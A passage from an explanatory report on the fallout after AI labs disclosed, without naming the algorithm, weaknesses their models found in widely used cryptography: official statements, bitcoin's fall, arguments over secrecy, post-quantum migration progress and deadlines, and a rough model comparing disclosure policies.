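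Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the government's announcements. In a post that Soghoian summarizes, Joyce called the migration a strategic priority and not an emergency. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) similarly reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

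NIST was the obvious organization to clear up the confusion, since it publishes the standards that civilian systems use. It issued its statement late in the afternoon of 3 December (NIST, 2026). Soghoian reports that NIST named no algorithms, expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards, and told organizations to speed up their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. NIST also said it was reviewing how long the older standards would remain adequate.

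Soghoian thought that when NIST expressed confidence, it was referring only to Anthropic's published research, not to the secret discoveries. He also complained that NIST had not linked to the statement from its home page or news pages. As a result, the public got most of its technical information from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

### The fall in bitcoin

Bitcoin payments depend on elliptic-curve signatures, so investors reacted quickly to the warnings.

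Bitcoin closed near $59,600 on 1 December, the day before the government's announcement. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that it had reached a two-year low by 3 December. According to Bitcoin Magazine figures cited in The Rupture Brief, it stood near $43,200 on the afternoon of 5 December, down about 28% in four days. With roughly 20 million bitcoins in existence, the fall cut their total value by about $330 billion.

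Other news may have contributed, but traders were clearly following the announcements. Within three minutes of the labs' joint statement, bitcoin's price rose about 3%, from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700. It lost that gain by mid-afternoon. The labs had said there was no immediate threat, but not whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin's signatures.

Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that four wallets, unused since bitcoin's first year, each moved 50 bitcoins to newer and more secure types of address on 3 December, hours after the warning. Nobody has shown that the warning was the reason.

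The fall in bitcoin's price shows a drawback of warning about a weakness without naming the algorithm. Everyone who relies on an algorithm that might be affected has to consider the worst case, even if theirs turns out to be sound. Listing more safe algorithms would have reassured some of them, but it would also have helped attackers, and leaving bitcoin's algorithm off the list would have alarmed bitcoin owners even more.

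### The labs' defense

The labs had to defend both looking for weaknesses and keeping the methods secret. They argue that they test models' skill at breaking cryptography to learn what the models can do before releasing them. This is a strong argument, because without such tests a customer might be the first to discover that a released model could break a widely used algorithm.

They also point out that cryptographers have always tested algorithms by attacking them, and trust those that survive. Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, defended this kind of research in Fortune on 4 December. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

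Recent experience supports Goldwasser. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and in recent months each has found weaknesses in deployed cryptography. The best open-weight models are only months behind theirs. If the two labs had agreed not to look, someone else with a similar model could have found the weaknesses and told no one.

But Goldwasser's argument is about whether to do the research, not whether to keep the results secret. It even implies that secrecy can't last long, because adversaries who can make similar discoveries don't need the labs' papers. Finding a weakness early is useful only if defenders replace the algorithm before someone hostile finds the same weakness. The labs therefore need to persuade people to replace the algorithm, even though they have withheld the most convincing evidence.

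Withholding the method is easier to defend here than it was for Google's quantum circuits, which no existing computer can run. The labs have not said what computers their attacks need or how long the attacks would take. If an attack could run on today's machines, publishing it would help attackers immediately, while most defenders would need years to respond.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, argues more broadly that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Knodel writes mainly about the rumors before the lattice papers, and says everyone should have waited for the disclosure instead of speculating. That advice was reasonable for the lattice papers, which Anthropic published within days of the first rumors, but it is harder to follow when nobody has given a date for the next announcement.

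The labs are tightening their own security and strengthening the safeguards that stop their models, both those they sell and those they use internally, from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without these safeguards, a customer who guessed which algorithm was weak might ask a model to repeat the discovery.

Such safeguards may also block academics who want to test an algorithm before people depend on it, as Anthropic tested HAWK. The labs did not mention an exception for academics. Anthropic already gives vetted security professionals access to restricted abilities, and it could do the same for cryptographers. Otherwise, only the labs will be able to use these tools to study the security of widely used algorithms.

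### The critics' case

Critics' strongest objection is that the labs did not name an algorithm. The Rupture Brief notes that each operator has to decide alone whether the labs' 2027 deadline should apply to its systems.

Withholding the name of a weak algorithm could delay its replacement. Suppose a hospital has 300 systems, 40 of which use the algorithm, and can replace ten a month. If it knew which algorithm was affected, it could replace all 40 in four months. If it had to choose systems at random, it would have replaced only about five of the 40 by then, and it might need two and a half years to reach the last one. Knowing the name would help less if nearly all the hospital's systems used the algorithm, or if the hospital had other good reasons to replace some of them first.

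Rumors make the labs' silence less useful. An attacker with a capable model can test a rumor with little effort, but a hospital's managers are unlikely to approve an expensive project because of a blog post. Once well-known cryptographers had published their guesses, attackers had a short list to try, while many defenders were still waiting for official advice. This weakens the case for withholding the algorithm's name, but not the method. If the guesses are wrong, though, naming the algorithm would still help attackers a great deal.

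Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration. The world spent years planning and testing repairs for the Y2K bug, which threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000. This time organizations may try to replace their cryptography without that preparation, which would cost more and could take important systems offline. The labs and agencies tried to prevent panic by repeating that the threat was not immediate. But the NSA had told some operators to act immediately, and Prince had told everyone not to underestimate the danger.

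Another objection is that few people outside the companies and governments can check the claims. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. This secrecy protects the method but also silences the people whose judgment the public would trust most. The Cryptography Incident Review Group published an independent assessment on the day the lattice papers appeared, but neither it nor any comparable group has published an assessment of the secret discoveries.

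A small panel could publish an assessment without revealing the method. It could state how many of its members had read the attack, whether they agreed it was correct, and whether they thought the labs' description of the danger was fair. That would also answer people who suspect the labs of exaggerating to impress investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only two weeks before the joint statement.

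Secrecy also concentrates valuable knowledge. The Rupture Brief argues that two AI labs and the officials they consult are becoming the private owners of knowledge about where the internet's cryptography fails. The group is somewhat larger than that, since at least one other company and the British government have been briefed. But its members can protect themselves first, while everyone else has to rely on them to decide when to share more.

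Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret to use them. If it did, the country could have begun an orderly migration years ago. Only people with access to classified information can answer this, and no public evidence shows that the agency knew. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as new suggests that the NCSC had not seen it before, but he may have meant only that it was new to the public. Soghoian doubts that the government's process for reviewing software flaws covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

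The labs could meet some of these objections without helping attackers. They could publish the fingerprint of a document describing what they knew on 5 December, so that people could later check whether the labs had described the threat honestly. They could also set a date for their next announcement, even if they had little to add by then. Operators could plan around the date, and the labs would have to reconsider regularly whether secrecy was still protecting anyone.

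## How much time defenders need

Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. US government agencies have until 2035 to move their lowest-priority systems. An attack would have to stay secret much longer to protect those agencies than to protect the labs. The right policy therefore depends on how fast different defenders can migrate and how much a warning speeds them up.

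### The steps of a migration

A migration begins with an inventory of every place where an organization uses public-key cryptography. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memo to federal agencies, White House budget director Vought (2026) writes that searching by hand often misses too much and recommends tools that scan code and network traffic. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, quoted by gHale, would also list the algorithms a company used in the past. Thieves may still have encrypted data from an old break-in.

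Some of the later steps have to happen in order. For example, an authority must set up new systems for signing certificates before anyone can issue them, according to R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026).

| Step | What has to happen | Progress or obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Each organization finds where it uses the old algorithms | US agencies' plans allow until 2027 |
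| Standards | NIST chooses new algorithms, and other bodies add them to protocols | NIST finished its main standards after about ten years |
| Software libraries | Developers add the algorithms, and laboratories test the result | Only 16 implementations had passed the US government's test by September |
| Hardware | Owners replace devices that they can't update | Many devices stay in use for a decade or more |
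| Certificates | Authorities issue new certificates, and browsers accept them | The first large-scale issuing should start in 2027 |
| Switching off | Both ends of every connection refuse the old algorithm | Owners have to wait for their slowest users |

Now that the main standards are finished, replacing hardware and switching off the old cryptography are likely to take longest. Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs, whom gHale also quotes, points to laptops, routers, firewalls and door badge readers, where the manufacturer may have made the cryptography unchangeable. A company that bought such a router in December 2026 and kept it for ten years would still be using it after the last US deadline.

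Switching off an old algorithm is slow because websites don't want to lose visitors with older browsers. But while a site still accepts the algorithm, an attacker who can break it may be able to trick a browser and the site into using it. After the algorithm is gone, the site's owner still has to replace every password and access token it protected. Cloudflare (2026) warned in April that replacing signatures would take "years, not months" for these reasons.

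Cloudflare began preparing for post-quantum cryptography in 2019 and turned on post-quantum encryption for all its customers' websites in 2022. In December 2026, it moved its date for finishing from 2029 to 2027 (Cloudflare, 2026). If it meets that date, the work will have taken eight years for a well-prepared company that has its own cryptographers and can update its software whenever it likes.

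### Where the move stood in late 2026

The web has made the most progress on setting up shared keys. GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) reports that 73% of human connections to Cloudflare's network now use post-quantum protection for this step, up from just over 65% in April.

This figure covers only the connection between visitors and Cloudflare. To fetch a page, Cloudflare often has to make a second connection to the website's own computer, called the origin server. In September, about 70% of browser traffic reached Cloudflare with post-quantum protection, but only about 15% of its customers' origin servers used it.

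GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains why nobody should subtract one number from the other. The first counts requests, so busy sites weigh more, while the second counts each server once. If only one of 100 websites has upgraded its server, and that site receives 90% of all visits, the share of upgraded servers is 1%, but the upgrade covers 90% of visits. The share of visits protected all the way is therefore unknown, and visitors can't see from their browser how the second connection works.

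| What was counted | Share using post-quantum algorithms | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Human connections to Cloudflare, for setting up keys | 73% | December 2026 |
| Origin servers of Cloudflare's customers, for setting up keys | About 15% | September 2026 |
| Certificates that the security company Artemis sees among its customers | None | December 2026 |

The move to post-quantum certificates has barely started. Even the 73% of connections with post-quantum keys rely on older signatures to prove who runs the website. Artemis told gHale that 95% of its customers' certificates use RSA with 2,048-bit keys. Its customers may not be typical, but no sample would look very different while the main certificate authorities are still preparing to issue post-quantum certificates.

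Post-quantum key exchange was adopted before post-quantum certificates because fewer people had to act. Browser makers and companies such as Cloudflare added it to software they control, and most users got it in an ordinary update. Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide* lists Chrome, Edge and Firefox among the browsers that support it. A new kind of certificate also needs an authority to issue it and browser makers to trust that authority.

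Post-quantum signatures are also larger, which can strain slow connections. Cloudflare plans to use Merkle Tree Certificates, which reduce the extra data by letting an authority sign a large batch of certificates at once. Ferreira (2026), in *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*, reports that the new certificates will replace Cloudflare's existing ones in 2027. Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue them by the end of March. But Zorz (2026), in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*, notes that the company has had to apply to four root programs, which decide which authorities browsers and operating systems trust.

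Comparable figures for banks and industrial equipment are scarce. A bank's website may be among the 73% while its payment terminals and the links between its data centers use older algorithms. Industrial equipment probably lags further, since it lasts longer and its owners often can't update it. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor told Otto that the work would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff. Regulators could collect these figures. Without them, nobody can say how long an attack on such systems would need to stay secret.

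### The deadlines

President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June 2026. It covers civilian agencies' most valuable systems and those whose failure would do the most harm. These systems must use post-quantum algorithms for setting up keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031.

The order sets a 2030 deadline only for keys in the most important systems and gives no date for other systems. Vought's memo, issued two days later, set 2035 for those other systems and allowed agencies to consider the risk and whether suitable products are on sale. Otto incorrectly reported that the order had moved the whole federal deadline from 2035 to 2030.

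| Who | What they must do or plan to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | Choose quantum-resistant algorithms in new equipment | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish their own migration | First half of 2027 |
| Cloudflare | Finish its own migration | End of 2027 |
| Google | Finish its own migration | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Replace key establishment in important systems | End of 2030 |
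| British organizations with valuable data or critical systems | Finish their highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Replace signatures in important systems | End of 2031 |
| US civilian agencies | Replace the rest | 2035 |

The NSA's purchasing rule comes first because the equipment an agency buys today determines what it will run in ten years. The executive order puts similar pressure on companies. It gave officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule requiring certain federal contractors to meet NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030.

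Officials set all the government dates with quantum computers in mind. On 2 December, the NSA and two other agencies said the administration had sped up its work as AI advanced, but they gave no new dates. Britain also kept its date, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) observes that only the NCSC's tone and reasons had changed.

A deadline for starting can matter as much as one for finishing. US agencies had to submit their migration plans by 22 October, so they should have had a list of priorities when the December warning came. A company without a plan by then has to spend its first months finding out what systems it has.

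### Medical records and a website login

Mosca's theorem helps show whether these dates are early enough. Under the theorem, data is at risk of exposure if the number of years it must stay secret (X) plus the number of years migration takes (Y) is greater than the number of years until an attack (Z).

Z depends on when the first attack comes, whether from a quantum computer or from mathematics, and the timing of both has become harder to predict. In April, Cloudflare described an estimate by the company Oratomic that a neutral-atom quantum computer could break a common elliptic curve with only about 10,000 qubits. An IBM executive could not rule out quantum attacks on valuable targets by 2029.

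Suppose attackers will be able to break the encryption in five years (Z). A hospital must keep its medical records private for 25 years (X) and will finish migrating in four (Y), so X + Y is 29 years, far more than Z. Somebody who copies an encrypted record from the network today could read it in five years, when it should stay private for another 20.

Even an overnight migration would not protect that record, because X alone is greater than Z, but it would protect the records the hospital sends afterwards. If the hospital sends a million records a year, finishing the migration in two years instead of four protects two million more of them.

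A website's certificate has to prove the site's identity only at the moment of login, so X is zero. If migration takes four years (Y) and forgery becomes possible in five (Z), the site finishes a year early. If migration takes seven years, forgers have two years in which to impersonate the site.

A thief can use the password sent during that login until someone changes it. If a customer keeps the same password for ten years, X is ten years. The site can shorten X by requiring new passwords after it migrates, but a hospital can't do the same for medical records because it can't change its patients' diagnoses.

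The theorem also affects which algorithms to replace first. When an attack is far off, replacing keys is more urgent than replacing signatures, because spies can already record traffic to decrypt later, but nobody can forge a signature yet. Cloudflare argues that the priority reverses when an attack is close. Stolen data is serious, but a forged software update or login can give an attacker control of a whole system. The executive order puts keys a year ahead of signatures, which suits a distant attack better than a near one.

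If breaking one key takes weeks and a lot of money, attackers will choose keys that stay valuable for years, such as those that sign software or other certificates, so owners should replace those first. If breaking a key is quick, Cloudflare notes, a spy might prefer to read recorded traffic rather than forge anything, because forgery is easier to notice.

### Publish, warn or stay silent

A lab that has broken a widely used algorithm could publish the attack now, warn people now but withhold the method, or stay silent. A rough calculation can compare these policies by estimating the average time a system would spend in danger under each. For each of the next five years, it multiplies the share of systems that still use the algorithm by the chance that attackers have the method, then adds the five results.

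Every input here is an assumption:

| Assumption | Publish now | Warn now, withhold the method | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all systems that migrate each year | 25% | 20% | 10% |
| Chance each year that attackers find the method | They have it at once | 30% | 20% |

The calculation also assumes that attackers don't already have the method and can use it as soon as they get it. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes that attackers find the method at the start of a year and that systems migrate at the end of one.

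The inputs are guesses with some support from earlier cases. At 25% a year, migration takes four years, slightly longer than the web needed to replace SHA-1 once Microsoft had set its dates. At 10% a year, it takes ten years, close to the US government's schedule for its last systems. The 20% chance of rediscovery is near the highest rate that researchers measured for ordinary software. The 30% is not based on a measurement, and reflects how a warning helps people looking for the same attack.

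In the third year after a warning, for example, 60% of systems still haven't migrated, and the chance that attackers have the method has reached 66%. Multiplying the two gives 39% of a year, or 4.7 months. The next table shows the total for all five years and how it changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Publish now | Warn now | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | 30 months | 19 months | 21 months |
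| After a warning, the yearly chance of rediscovery is 40% | 30 months | 23 months | 21 months |
| After a warning, only 15% of systems migrate each year | 30 months | 23 months | 21 months |
| The yearly chance of rediscovery is 50%, with or without a warning | 30 months | 26 months | 37 months |
| Nobody can run the attack for the first three years | 3 months | 6 months | 10 months |

The ranking of policies changes most with whether anyone can run the attack. Publishing is the worst policy under the original assumptions, but the best if the attack takes three years to become usable, because most systems will have migrated by then. This supports Gidney's case for publishing Google's quantum circuits, but it doesn't support publishing an attack that works on ordinary computers.

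Over five years, warning and silence give similar results, and a small change in either of two guesses changes which does better. But at the end of the five years, half the systems still use the broken algorithm under silence, while none do after a warning. Over ten years, the original assumptions give 19 months in danger with a warning and 35 with silence. Warning also does better over ten years in the two rows where silence did better over five.

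Keeping an attack secret looks worst when rivals are likely to find it anyway. If they have a 50% chance of finding it each year, secrecy leaves systems in danger for longer than publishing does. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses within months of each other, so a lab should take the possibility of rediscovery seriously.

The calculation understates the harm of publishing because it treats a single intelligence agency with the method as no less dangerous than every criminal on the internet, though publication would give the method to all of them. It also leaves out traffic recorded before a system migrates, which attackers can still read afterward. Including it would strengthen the case for a warning over silence, because the earlier a system migrates, the less of this traffic attackers can record.

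### Larger keys, hybrids and shorter certificates

Owners who can't migrate yet have a few stopgaps. The NSA suggested larger keys for older algorithms, such as 3,072-bit keys for RSA. By NIST's usual ratings, breaking a 3,072-bit key with known methods on ordinary computers takes about 65,000 (2^16) times as much work as breaking a 2,048-bit key. The longer key would only triple or quadruple the work for a quantum computer, because that work grows roughly with the cube of the key's length.

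While an attack is secret, owners can't know how much a larger key would protect them, if at all. The labs could say whether larger keys help, but that would also give attackers a clue about the method.

Hybrids are a better stopgap where both ends support them. In the hybrid Cloudflare uses, the browser's first message contains material for both an older elliptic-curve method and ML-KEM. The server answers with material for both. Each side then computes two shared secrets and combines them into a single key.

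Vought called hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and told agencies to weigh the costs carefully. Five months later, after Anthropic's results had slightly weakened confidence in ML-KEM, the Cryptography Incident Review Group encouraged their use. The group's advice is more convincing for data that must stay private for decades, since a hybrid adds little work for a browser or server on each connection. However, hybrid key exchange does not protect against forged certificates.

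This kind of hybrid depends on TLS 1.3, which US agencies have until 2 January 2030 to support. Many organizations could support it much sooner, because modern software often needs only a change of settings.

Shorter certificate lifetimes speed up the move to a new algorithm. If certificates last 90 days, the old ones expire within three months of an authority changing its algorithm, whereas many SHA-1 certificates were due to expire after Microsoft's deadline. Short lifetimes also protect a website's own key from slow attacks, provided the site creates a new key with each certificate. An attacker who needs six months to break a key will finish after the site has stopped using it.

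They do not protect against an attacker who breaks a certificate authority's own key, because the attacker can then issue new certificates at any time.

### The danger of rushing

The R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, worried about the word "immediate" in the NSA's advice. It distinguished between starting a migration immediately, which means finding the money and making the inventory, and trying to finish one immediately. Trying to finish immediately would put new algorithms on equipment that can't handle them and cause outages.

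For some organizations, an outage is worse than a delay. A hospital that breaks the connection between its monitors and its nurses' station may harm patients the same day, while an attacker with the secret method might never target that hospital. Developers who rush to write new post-quantum software may also introduce flaws like the one Claude found in wolfSSL.

Testing is one protection, but it takes time. Only 16 tested implementations were available by September, so federal buyers had to choose from a few suppliers. The executive order told NIST to speed up the testing program by 19 December. Vought also scheduled pilots and some early migrations for 2027 and 2028, before most of the important systems move. That sequence is sensible, though agencies could start their pilots sooner and still learn from them.

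A rushed buyer may also get equipment that is just as hard to change next time. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) says that cryptography is now developing faster than organizations are used to. If somebody improved the attack on the lattice problem behind ML-KEM, a device with the algorithm fixed in its hardware would need replacing again.

Vought tells agencies to put the choice of algorithm in a configuration file, so an administrator can change it without new software. According to gHale, the NSA also advises that equipment have spare memory and processing power, because the next algorithm may need more of both.

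Small organizations can do little of this themselves. A clinic that rents its software and stores its records in the cloud has to wait for its suppliers. According to Otto, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, advised organizations to find out what their cloud provider plans to do. Skelly would ask every supplier for its plan in writing and, if a supplier had none, take that as its answer.
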